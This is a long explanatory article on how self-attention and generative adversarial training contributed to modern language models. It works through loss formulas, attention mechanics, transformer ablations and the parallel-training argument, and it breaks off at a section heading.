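# Self-attention and generative adversarial training: what each contributed to modern language models

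## Two different kinds of advance: an architecture and a training method

Self-attention and generative adversarial training are machine learning techniques from the mid-2010s. Self-attention is an operation inside a neural network in which each word of a passage takes in information from the other words, more from some than from others. It is the central operation in the transformer, the network design used by nearly all large language models, which are the systems that write the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Generative adversarial training is a way to train a network to produce images or other data by having it compete with a second network, which is trained to distinguish the first network's output from real data. The pair is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN, and GANs were the leading method of image generation in the late 2010s.

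Many accounts of modern AI describe self-attention as the most important advance. In 2016, at least one leading researcher named GANs instead. Comparing the two takes care because self-attention is part of a network's design, GANs are a way to train networks, and a single system can use both.

### Networks, tokens and the next-token loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of simple computing elements. Each element multiplies the signals from the previous layer by weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. The weights start out random, and training changes them in many small steps. In each step, software runs the network on some examples, measures the error, works out which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions.

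A model's builders must choose an architecture and a training objective before training starts. The architecture specifies how many layers the model has, what each layer computes, and which elements feed into which others. The training objective is the quantity that training maximizes or minimizes. The architecture makes some functions easy to learn and others hard, while the objective determines which function the model is trained to approximate.

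Neural networks work on numbers, so a language system first has to split text into units from a fixed list, called tokens, and give each one a number. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) used whole words as tokens. It kept the 30,000 most frequent words in each language, English and French, and replaced every other word with a single "unknown" marker, so most names and technical terms were lost. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used a shared list of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. Many were pieces of words, so the system could build a rare word from its parts. Language models still mostly use tokens of this kind.

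A language model takes the tokens so far and outputs, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024), a set of lecture slides on a standard textbook, gives the example "Thanks for all the". The model assigns some probability to "fish" and some to every other word in its vocabulary. To write text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again.

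The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Bahdanau and his co-authors wrote the probability of a translation in this form. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign and averaging gives the error measure, or loss, for next-token prediction:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

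Here $T$ is the number of tokens to predict, $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. Each term is the surprisal of one actual token, which is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Suppose a model reads "Thanks" and has to predict the rest of "Thanks for all the fish". It gives "for" a probability of 0.5, then "all" 0.25, "the" 0.5 and "fish" 0.125. The surprise for each word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the surprises are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.21. If training raises the probability of "fish" to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.87 and the probability of the four words together rises from 1 in 128 to 1 in 32. The method is also called maximum likelihood because lowering the average surprise is equivalent to raising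 the probability of the real text.

Doing well at this objective can take knowledge of the world. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google gives an example in Antikythera's *Transformers*, a chapter of his book on intelligence. Someone drops a bowling ball on a violin and has to get "it" repaired. In Spanish, the ending of the verb depends on which object "it" is, because the word for ball is feminine and the word for violin is masculine. Grammar alone does not determine which object is meant, so a model that reliably predicts the right ending must have learned something about which one is likely to break.

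Next-token prediction is also older than the transformer. As Wollowski's slides point out, feed-forward networks, recurrent networks (which read a sequence in order and keep what they have read in a fixed-size state) and simple models that count short runs of words are all word predictors. The objective stayed the same when language modelling moved from recurrent networks to transformers. Self-attention therefore does not explain whatever part of language models' success comes from next-token prediction itself or from the amount of text.

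### How information moves, and what training rewards

In self-attention, the network compares each token with the other tokens in the same sequence, turns the comparisons into weights, and takes a weighted average of information from those tokens. *Transformer*, Google's public introduction to the design (Uszkoreit, 2017), gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". When the network computes its new representation of "bank", it can give "river" a high weight and so determine in a single step which kind of bank the sentence is about. Attention is the transformer's "sole position-mixing operation" (*Attention*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning); the feed-forward layers process each token separately.

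A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into samples, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. Training makes the discriminator better at telling generated samples from real ones and the generator better at fooling it. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

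Self-attention concerns how information moves inside a network, while adversarial training concerns what the network's training rewards. The definition of a GAN doesn't specify the architecture of either of its networks. Goodfellow and colleagues mostly used multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers without attention. For one run on small colour photographs, they switched to convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, but kept the same adversarial method. They noted that in theory any differentiable function would work, meaning any function whose output changes smoothly enough for training to determine which way to adjust the weights.

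Bahdanau and colleagues changed the architecture in the same way, but under maximum likelihood. They trained two translation systems on the same data with the same procedure, for about five days each. RNNencdec used one recurrent network to compress the English sentence into a single vector (a list of numbers) of fixed size, and a second to write the French from it. RNNsearch used attention, taking a new weighted average over all the words of the English sentence for each French word. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, the versions trained on sentences of up to 50 words reached 17.8 without attention and 26.8 with it. The encoder of RNNsearch also read the sentence in both directions, which may account for some of the nine-point difference. This was not yet self-attention, because the French words drew on the English sentence and not on one another.

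Attention and adversarial training can also go together. In 2018 Han Zhang, Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors put self-attention layers into both networks of an image GAN and called the result the Self-Attention GAN, or SAGAN. That makes four combinations, with a real system for each:

| | Maximum likelihood | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attention | RNNencdec (2014), translation | The original GAN (2014), images |
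| Attention | RNNsearch (2014), translation | SAGAN (2018), images |

The transformer and the language models built on it belong in the same cell as RNNsearch. The table also shows that attention competed with recurrent and convolutional networks, while adversarial training competed with maximum likelihood. Goodfellow and colleagues offered their method as a way around the difficult probability calculations that maximum likelihood often requires. But a GAN's generator produces samples without giving explicit probabilities for them, so the next-token formula can't be used to calculate its loss.

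### From Montreal to Google, 2014 to 2017

Both lines of work came out of one research group in 2014. Ian Goodfellow was a student of Yoshua Bengio at the University of Montreal when he, Bengio and six others published the GAN paper in June. The attention paper followed in September. Its first author, Dzmitry Bahdanau, was a 23-year-old intern in Bengio's lab who had never done academic research before, as Natalie Wolchover recounts in Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026). When Bengio later shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, the awarding body listed both attention and GANs among his breakthroughs (reprinted in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio is awarded the 'the Nobel Prize of computing'*).

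GANs attracted more attention at first. In a public question-and-answer session in July 2016, Yann LeCun, who would share that Turing Award, put adversarial training first among recent breakthroughs in deep learning. He called it and its variants "the most interesting idea in the last 10 years in ML", according to the excerpts in KDnuggets' *Yann LeCun Quora Session Overview* (2016). He argued in general terms that a discriminator has to form a good internal representation of the data, which other systems could then use. But the results he mentioned were all images: generated bedrooms, and faces with glasses added or removed through arithmetic on the generator's input.

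Attention had become common in translation systems, nearly always as an addition to a recurrent network. A few groups had also used self-attention for tasks such as reading comprehension. In 2017, Vaswani and seven colleagues at Google dropped the recurrent network altogether, as Jakob Uszkoreit had proposed, and built the transformer, a translation system in which attention alone carried information between words. It beat the best earlier results on a standard English-to-German test by more than 2 BLEU points. Within a few years there were transformers trained on general text, including OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Google's chatbot model LaMDA.

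Machine-learning conferences have since honoured both 2014 papers. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 85,000 citations of the GAN paper and praised its influence on generative modelling; vision was the only kind of data it mentioned. The attention paper was later runner-up for the equivalent prize at ICLR, which described the mechanism as the foundation of transformers and large language models (ICLR, 2025). GANs are prominent for images and attention for language in these announcements, though awards reflect reputation and can't establish what each paper caused.

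### The claim in four premises

By October 2026, attention was getting much more credit. In the column, Wolchover traces everything that has followed the release of ChatGPT, from the data centres to the talk of existential risk, back to Bahdanau's internship, writing that "it all starts, in some sense," with him. Wolchover treats attention as the key to the current AI revolution and asks why.

As history this is fair enough, since the line from RNNsearch to the transformer to ChatGPT is well documented. As a claim about causes it needs more support. A component can stand at the start of a chain of events and still be replaceable, if something else would have led to much the same place. The claim that self-attention was the key architectural advance behind language models rests on four premises:

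1. Self-attention made training parallel. A recurrent network has to finish with one token before it can start on the next, whereas a transformer in training can work on all the tokens of a text at once.
2. Self-attention gives direct access to earlier text. A token can draw on any earlier token within the model's reach in one step, however far back it is, without relying on a summary that the network has rewritten many times in between.
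3. A network with self-attention gains more from added compute than its predecessors did.
4. No available alternative would have done as well.

Before the transformer, convolutional translation systems such as ByteNet and ConvS2S computed all positions in parallel, as Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged. In those systems, however, the number of operations needed to connect two words grew with the distance between them, while in the transformer it stayed constant. The architectural case for attention in 2017 therefore depended on combining parallel training with direct access between distant words.

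The premise about compute is that the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks grows with model size, which is a stronger claim than that transformers took less compute to train. As an illustration, suppose a recurrent network needed twice the compute of a transformer to reach the same loss at every size. Somewhat better hardware would make up for that fixed difference. If the factor instead rose from 2 to 20 as the models grew, recurrent networks would fall further behind with every increase in compute. Only a growing gap would explain why the very large models are transformers, and finding one takes experiments across a wide range of sizes.

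Whether an alternative to self-attention would have done as well depends on the date. In 2017 the candidates were convolutional networks and the LSTM (long short-term memory), the recurrent design that then led language modelling. Researchers have since developed linear attention, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and hybrid models that mix it or recurrent layers with the original kind of attention. A recent design that matches the transformer would show that language models no longer need the original form of self-attention everywhere, but it would be much weaker evidence that anyone could have built large language models without it in 2017. If an alternative would have done as well and the other premises hold, self-attention was a good route to large language models and the first that anyone found, but not the key to them.

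The claim that self-attention mattered more than adversarial training applies only to language models, and the answer for images or sound could well be different. The two techniques have different roles in a system, so comparing a transformer directly with a GAN would not settle the question, and it is fairer to test each technique separately. The test for self-attention is to replace the attention layers with something else, keep next-token prediction, and measure how much worse the model gets for the same compute. The test for adversarial training is to measure how much models improved when researchers used it on text, either instead of maximum likelihood or on top of it.

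## How self-attention works

### A translator without a single summary vector

In neural translators of early 2014, such as RNNencdec, one network (the encoder) read the English sentence and passed a single vector to another (the decoder), which wrote the French. The vector had the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this fixed length was a bottleneck, because earlier experiments had shown that translations got worse quickly as sentences got longer.

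One sentence in the test set says a doctor can admit patients to a hospital because of "his status as a health care worker". The network without attention translated the first half correctly but ended with the French for "depending on his state of health".

Their remedy was to keep a vector for every English word. The vector for word $j$, written $h_j$, joined the states of two recurrent networks, one reading forwards and one backwards, and had 2,000 numbers. Before writing French word $i$, the decoder compared its own current state $s_{i-1}$ with each of these vectors, using a small feed-forward network $a$ that gave each pair a score:

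$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The middle formula, the softmax function, turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, with the largest weights on the highest scores. The last formula uses these weights to average the English vectors, and the decoder uses that average, $c_i$, to help choose the next French word. The training data did not mark which English words matched which French ones, but because every step is a smooth function, training could adjust the scoring network along with the rest of the model using only the translation loss.

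The resulting weights were sensible. French reverses the word order of "European Economic Area". When the system wrote "zone", it put most weight on "Area", then moved back one word at a time for "économique" and "européenne". When it translated "the man" as "l'homme", it put weight on both English words while writing "l'", since the form of the French article depends on the noun.

Attention also removed the problem with length. The system trained on sentences of up to 50 words did no worse on sentences of 50 words or more, while the scores of the network without attention fell steeply. Even an attention system trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.5 BLEU, higher than the network without attention trained on sentences of up to 50. Moses, a conventional system that pieced translations together from stored phrases, still did better on the full test set, with a score of 33.3.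 The attention system outscored it only after extra training and only on sentences without unknown words (36.2 against 35.6).

*Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) gives a cleaner estimate of attention's effect than RNNsearch's nine-point gain, because it added one change at a time to an English-to-German system. Reversing the order of the English words gained 1.3 BLEU, dropout (switching off random elements during training) gained 1.4, and attention then gained 2.8. Attention's gain was the largest of the three but much smaller than RNNsearch's, though the language pairs were different.

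### From two sequences to one

In these systems, recurrent networks still carried information from word to word within each sentence. Self-attention carries that information using the same kind of weighted average, taken within a single sequence, so Vaswani and colleagues could remove the recurrent network.

The transformer differs from the 2014 system in two other ways. The 2014 system used each vector $h_j$ twice, first in the scoring network to compute a weight and then in the average. The transformer computes a separate vector for each use. It also replaces the scoring network with a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. The two ways of scoring take a similar number of operations in theory, but dot products are much faster in practice because a computer can calculate them all at once as a matrix multiplication.

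### The formula, step by step

Each token starts as a vector $x_i$, which the network looks up in a table with one row per token in the vocabulary. In the smaller of the two 2017 models, the "base" model, it had 512 numbers. An attention layer multiplies this vector by three matrices of weights:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to produce the token's query, key and value. It compares the query of token $i$ with the keys of all the tokens to determine how much weight each one gets, then uses those weights to average the values. Training sets the three matrices, and the layer uses the same three at every position. The layer computes the attention weights afresh for each text, so the same network can connect different words in different sentences.

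The score for a pair of tokens is the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If the entries of both vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product is a sum of $d$ terms that each have variance 1. The sum therefore has variance $d$ and a typical size of $\sqrt{d}$, which is 8 when $d$ is 64. Two scores that differ by 8 give softmax weights in a ratio of about 3,000 to 1, so without scaling, nearly all the weight would go to one token. Small changes in the scores would then hardly change the weights, and the gradients used for training would be very small. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ brings the typical size back to 1. Vaswani and his co-authors suspected that this problem was why unscaled dot products had done worse than a scoring network in earlier experiments when $d$ was large.

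The softmax turns the scaled scores into weights, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all the tokens as the rows of three matrices, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, gives the whole operation in one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ is a square table with one score for every pair of tokens, and the softmax works on each row separately. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of scores. Linear attention avoids this quadratic growth.

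This example uses the sentence "Rivers have banks" and invented vectors of two numbers each, so $d = 2$. The layer computes the output for "banks", whose query is (2, 0).

| Token | Key | Dot product with (2, 0) | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.768 | (10, 0) |
| have | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.045 | (0, 10) |
| banks | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.187 | (10, 10) |

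Dividing each exponential by their sum, 22.03, gives the weights. The first entry of the output is 0.768 × 10 + 0.045 × 0 + 0.187 × 10 = 9.55, and the second is 0.768 × 0 + 0.045 × 10 + 0.187 × 10 = 2.32. The new vector for "banks" is (9.55, 2.32), with more than three quarters of the weight on "Rivers".

### The mask, the heads and word order

During training, a language model receives the whole text, including the tokens it has to predict. To prevent it from copying them, the attention layer applies a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those tokens get no weight. In the example, "banks" is the last token, so the mask doesn't change its scores. For "have", the layer could use only "Rivers" and "have". If "have" also had the query (2, 0), its weights would be 0.94 for "Rivers", 0.06 for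 "have" and 0 for "banks". The mask also lets the model train on every position of a text in a single pass.

The 2017 translator needed the mask only in its decoder, because its encoder had the whole English sentence from the start. Other attention layers connected the two, with queries from the French side and keys and values from the English side, much as in the 2014 system. OpenAI's GPT models popularized a simpler layout for language modelling that uses only a decoder, in which all the attention is masked self-attention.

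A single weighted average blends everything a token draws on into one vector, but a verb may need its subject from one place and its object from another. The transformer therefore runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side in each layer. The base model had eight heads per layer, each with its own three matrices and with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. The layer joins the eight outputs into one vector of 512 numbers and multiplies it by another matrix, $W_O$. Because the heads are small, all eight together take about as much computation as one full-sized head. Vaswani and his co-authors plotted the attention weights for some sentences and found heads that did recognisably different things. Several connected "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase, and two others apparently helped to identify what "its" referred to.

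So far nothing in the calculation depends on word order. Without a mask, the word "dog" would get the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog", because the same three keys and values go into the average. The 2017 model fixed this by adding a vector to each token that depends only on its position:

$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d_{model}}}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d_{model}}}\right)$$

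Here $pos$ is the token's position, $d_{model}$ is the length of its vector (512), and $i$ numbers the pairs of entries in that vector. The first pair completes a cycle about every six tokens, and the last takes tens of thousands. With this choice, the vector for a position $k$ tokens further on is always the same linear function of the current one, which Vaswani and his co-authors hoped would make relative distances easy to learn. A table of learned position vectors worked almost equally well.

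Later models have mostly changed how they represent position. The timeline in *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) runs from learned position vectors in Google's BERT (2018), through several methods that add distance information to the scores, to rotary embeddings in 2021. A rotary embedding rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Rotating both by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens. If the angle is 30 degrees per position, "rivers" and "banks" are two positions apart, so the query and key that pointed in the same direction now differ by 60 degrees, and their dot product falls from 4 to 2. Real models split the vectors into many pairs of entries and rotate each pair at a different speed.

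### The rest of the transformer block

Attention is one of two main layers in a transformer block. The other is a feed-forward layer, which works on each token's vector separately:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

In the base model, $W_1$ expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, the maximum sets the negative ones to zero, and $W_2$ brings the result back to 512. Attention can't do this by itself, because once the attention weights are fixed, a head's output is just a weighted average of value vectors. In the example above, no choice of attention weights could have produced an entry larger than 10 or smaller than 0. Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, conclude from this property that an attention layer selects and moves content from the context but cannot create content that isn't there. The feed-forward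 layer also has more learned weights, with about 2.1 million in its two matrices in each block of the base model, compared with about 1 million in the four attention matrices.

Around each of the two layers runs a residual connection, also called a skip connection: the block adds the layer's output to its input instead of replacing it. A token's vector thus passes up the network with each layer adding something to it. Normalization, the remaining part, rescales each token's vector to a standard size so that the numbers don't grow or shrink out of control over many layers. The 2017 model normalized after each addition. A typical current block, as described in *GatedV* (2026), normalizes before each layer instead:

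$$X' = X + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(X)), \qquad X'' = X' + \text{FFN}(\text{Norm}(X'))$$

This block has rotary embeddings, a simpler normalization that skips subtracting the mean, and a feed-forward layer that multiplies one set of numbers by another. The overall design is still the one from 2017. After the last block, the model compares the final vector at each position with the vector of every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

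### The translation results of 2017

Vaswani and his co-authors tested the design on translation and scored it with BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words in the machine's output also occur in a human translation. Suppose the human translation is "the committee met in Paris on Monday morning" and the system writes "Tuesday" instead of "Monday". Then 7 of its 8 single words match, as do 5 of its 7 pairs, 4 of its 6 runs of three and 3 of its 5 runs of four. BLEU multiplies these four fractions to get 0.25, then takes the fourth root and multiplies by 100, for a score of 70.7. It also penalizes output that is too short. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set. A weakness of BLEU is that a translation with the wrong day scores well, while a correct one in different words could score close to zero.

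The larger of the two 2017 models scored 28.4 BLEU translating English to German. The best earlier result, from an ensemble (several networks that combine their predictions), was 26.4. From English to French it scored 41.8 after 3.5 days of training on eight GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks. The best earlier single model had scored 40.6 and the best ensemble 41.3. The French score is uncertain because the running text of the same paper gives 41.0, and a conference abstract by Vaswani and colleagues gives 41.1, with 27.5 for German. In every version, the transformer beat earlier single models, but its lead in French was small. The base model, trained for only 12 hours, beat all earlier systems on German with 27.3 but scored below several on French with 38.1.

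They also varied the base model one setting at a time and measured the effect on a separate set of English-to-German sentences:

| Version of the base model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Unchanged: 6 layers, 8 heads, keys of 64 numbers | 25.8 |
| 1 head | 24.9 |
| 4 heads | 25.5 |
| 16 heads | 25.8 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Keys of 32 numbers | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 numbers | 25.1 |
| 2 layers | 23.7 |
| Feed-forward layers half as wide | 25.4 |
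| Feed-forward layers twice as wide | 26.2 |
| Learned position vectors | 25.7 |

Using several heads instead of one raised the BLEU score by up to 0.9, as long as the heads did not become too small. Shrinking the keys to 16 numbers lowered the score more than halving the feed-forward layers did, although it removed fewer weights (7 million against 12 million). Vaswani and his co-authors took this as a sign that matching tokens is hard and that a more elaborate function than a dot product might work better. Most of these differences are below one point, and the table gives one score per setting with no measure of chance variation, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

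None of these variants removed attention, the feed-forward layers or the residual connections. The 2017 experiments therefore show that the whole design worked very well, but not how much self-attention contributed.

### Attention alone or the whole block

Stacked self-attention layers fail without the other parts of the transformer. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that as layers are added to a network of pure self-attention, its output approaches a rank-one matrix in which every token has the same vector, so the network loses the ability to tell tokens apart.

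It is natural that repeated averaging makes things more alike, but here it happens much faster than averaging alone would suggest. Split each token's vector into a part that all the tokens share and a remainder, and let $r$ be the typical size of the remainders. Softmax ignores any amount that is added to all the scores in a row. As a result, two tokens get different attention weights only because of products of two remainders, which have a size of about $r^2$. The layer then uses those weights to average the remainders, which have size $r$, so the outputs for two tokens differ by only about $r^3$. Each layer cubes the difference, and for $L$ layers with $H$ heads the bound is

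$$\|\text{res}(X^{L})\| \le \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d}}\right)^{\frac{3^{L}-1}{2}} \|\text{res}(X)\|^{3^{L}}$$

where $\text{res}$ stands for the remainders and $\beta$ limits the size of the weights. If the bracket equals 1 and the remainders start at 0.1, the bound is 0.001 after one layer, a billionth after two and $10^{-27}$ after three. Strictly, the theorem guarantees collapse only for small enough weights and remainders. In experiments it happened far more widely: when Dong and colleagues switched off the residual connections in three well-known transformers (BERT, ALBERT and XLNet), the token vectors quickly became alike in all three.

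Residual connections prevent this by letting information bypass each layer. In a network of six layers with two heads each, 12 routes pass through exactly one head, and one route passes through none and delivers the original vector unchanged. Only the long routes still collapse. Dong and co-authors trained small transformers to memorize labels and to sort letters, then made predictions using only routes of a given length. Routes through a single head were more than 80% accurate at memorizing and more than 60% accurate at sorting, while long routes did little better than guessing.

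They also found that feed-forward layers slow the collapse, but wrongly argued that normalization has no effect on it. In *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) constructed cases in which normalization, with suitable value matrices, keeps the tokens distinct at any depth. But they confirmed the main result and extended it to the causal mask of language models, where every token draws on the first one directly or indirectly.

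In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) trained language models of about 10 million weights and gradually reduced the strength of their residual connections from 1 to 0.02. The models collapsed even though the feed-forward layers and normalization stayed in place. Their loss rose to about 7.6 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms), roughly that of a model that predicts tokens only from how common each one is. More training did not help, because when all the tokens look alike, it makes no difference which ones a token draws on, so changing the query and key matrices does not lower the loss. Restoring the residual connections made the tokens distinct again in all 18 collapsed models, although the loss stayed above that of models that had never collapsed.

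Self-attention therefore could not have produced deep language models without residual connections. Vaswani and his co-authors took residual connections from a network for image recognition, and layer normalization from work published in 2016. But both were available to anyone building a recurrent or convolutional translator, so they can't by themselves explain why the transformer did better than those models.

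Gerber (2025), in *Attention Is Not All You Need*, varied the depth of the feed-forward layers from zero to three matrices per block and confirmed that they matter to a model's performance. Ndubuaku and his co-authors asked whether the layers matter because of what they compute or because of how many weights they hold. They removed the feed-forward layers from a 20-layer model and compared it with three standard transformers. The standard model with 20 layers had a loss 0.47 nats lower, but it also had more than three times as many weights. The one with the same training compute as the modified model had a loss 0.26 nats lower. The difference was only about 0.006 nats when the standard transformer had 4 layers and the same number of weights as the modified model.

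On this evidence, a network can mostly make up for missing feed-forward layers with more attention layers, but it then uses about twice the compute per token. The models were small, with at most 87 million weights, and were trained mainly on synthetic text full of reasoning. On ordinary web text the gap at equal size was larger, 0.04 nats, and was concentrated where the preceding text is little help and the model has to rely on knowledge stored in its weights.

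A language model has to mix information between tokens somehow, because otherwise it can't use earlier words to predict the next one. In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained models of 500 million weights with every attention layer replaced by a feed-forward layer of the same size, so that no information passed between tokens. Average accuracy on seven language tests fell from 51.9% to 40.0%, about what guessing would give (39.9%). Other variants kept the mixing but removed parts of the attention formula. When the attention weights were the same for every text, average accuracy was 48.0%, but accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 22.9% to 1.3%.

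In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025), Yihe Dong, the first author of the 2021 proof, ran a similar test with Noci and other colleagues. They left the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trained everything else. The loss on educational web text was 3.16, close to the 3.05 of a normal transformer. Random matrices still produce attention weights that depend on the tokens, and the rest of the network can learn to put useful information where those matrices pick it up. When they fixed the attention weights themselves at random values, so that the text had no influence on them, the loss rose to 4.08.

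The difference was greatest on a retrieval task, in which the model reads up to 30 pairs of symbols and then gives the partner of one of them. The normal transformer scored 100%, the one with random query and key matrices 97%, and the one with fixed attention weights 11%. Memorizing random facts depended more on the feed-forward layers. A model stored 2.98 bits per trainable weight when everything was trained, 2.25 with the query and key matrices frozen, and 1.13 with the feed-forward layers frozen. These results suggest that self-attention's specific contribution to the block is to let the content of the text determine which tokens exchange information, and that a model can get most of that benefit without training the query and key matrices.

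## Training on all positions at once

Like self-attention, recurrent networks carry information from earlier words to later ones, but they process the words one at a time, in order. The claim that self-attention made training parallel depends on this difference.

### A thousand steps or about forty

An LSTM passes two vectors from token to token, a memory $c$ and an output $h$. Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, give the formulas for one step. The network first computes four vectors from the current token's vector $x_t$ and the previous output. Without their constant terms, two of them are

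$$z_t = \tau(V_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1}), \qquad f_t = \sigma(V_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1})$$

The other two, $i_t$ and $o_t$, have the same formula as $f_t$ but their own learned matrices $U$ and $V$. The four vectors then determine the new memory and the new output:

$$c_t = i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}, \qquad h_t = c_t \odot o_t$$

The function $\sigma$ maps numbers to between 0 and 1, $\tau$ is another nonlinear function, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays, $i_t$ sets how much of the new material $z_t$ is added, and $o_t$ sets how much of the memory goes to the output. All four vectors depend on $h_{t-1}$, so step 500 can't begin until step 499 is complete.

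Both kinds of network have the whole text during training, but an LSTM must still process it in order because each state depends on the previous one. A transformer carries no such state from token to token. Within a layer, the query, key and value of token 500 of a 1,000-token text depend only on that token's vector from the layer below. One matrix multiplication produces the queries of all 1,000 tokens, another produces all the scores, and the causal mask hides the later tokens from each position. The model then outputs all 1,000 predictions together, which gives every term of the loss in one pass.

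For a text of 1,000 tokens, a six-layer LSTM takes just over 1,000 sequential steps, since each layer can start on a token as soon as the layer below has finished it. Training then runs back through the same chain to compute the gradients, which takes about 1,000 more steps. The forward pass of a six-block transformer takes about 40 sequential operations (seven per block, counting each matrix multiplication and each softmax as one), whether the text has ten tokens or 1,000.

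An attention layer does about as much arithmetic as an LSTM layer, but it can do nearly all of it at once. With vectors of 512 numbers, an LSTM layer has eight square matrices and does about 2.1 million multiplications per token. An attention layer has four such matrices, which take 1.05 million multiplications. At 1,000 tokens, the scores and weighted averages add another 1.02 million, for a total of 2.07 million. The transformer's feed-forward layers require additional multiplications.

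Recurrent networks could be trained partly in parallel. Martin and Cundy point out that the products $V x_t$ don't involve the state, so a program can compute them for the whole text in advance and then do only the products with $U$ in order. Programs can also process many texts at once, but each text takes up memory. As Vaswani and colleagues noted, fewer texts fit when they are long, which is when the sequential steps slow training most.

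### The 2017 comparison of layer types

Vaswani and his co-authors justified their choice by comparing four kinds of layer. In the version below, $n$ is the number of tokens, $d$ the length of each token's vector, $k$ the number of neighbouring tokens a convolution combines, and $r$ the number of neighbours each token attends to in a restricted form of attention. The formulas give growth rates without constant factors. The figures in brackets are for $n = 1{,}000$, $d = 512$, $k = 3$ and $r = 100$.

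| Layer type | Total operations | Sequential operations | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | $n^2 d$ (512 million) | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | $n d^2$ (262 million) | $n$ (1,000) | $n$ (1,000) |
| Convolutional | $k n d^2$ (786 million) | constant | $\log_k n$ (7) |
| Restricted self-attention | $r n d$ (51 million) | constant | $n/r$ (10) |

For a sequence of $n$ tokens, self-attention compares $n^2$ pairs, and each comparison is a dot product of two vectors of length $d$. A recurrent layer multiplies a vector by a $d \times d$ matrix once per token. A convolution does this $k$ times per token, once for each neighbour, but it can compute all positions at once.

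The path length between two tokens is the number of steps information takes to get from one to the other. In a recurrent layer, the information passes through every token in between. A stack of convolutions can cover 1,000 tokens in seven layers if each layer skips over more tokens than the one below, as in ByteNet. Without the skipping, the path length grows in proportion to $n/k$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is the width of the convolution, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* derives, so covering 1,000 tokens would take hundreds of layers.

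In the first column, self-attention takes fewer operations than recurrence only when the text has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers. Sentences in translation were usually that short. At 50 tokens, the formulas give 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for recurrence, but at 100,000 tokens attention needs almost 200 times as many as recurrence. The formula for attention also leaves out multiplication by the layer's four weight matrices, which takes a number of operations that grows as $n d^2$, so the actual reduction on short sentences was smaller than the table indicates.

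Self-attention and convolution tie on sequential operations, so by this measure the transformer had no advantage over the earlier convolutional translators.

### Large matrix multiplications and the GPU

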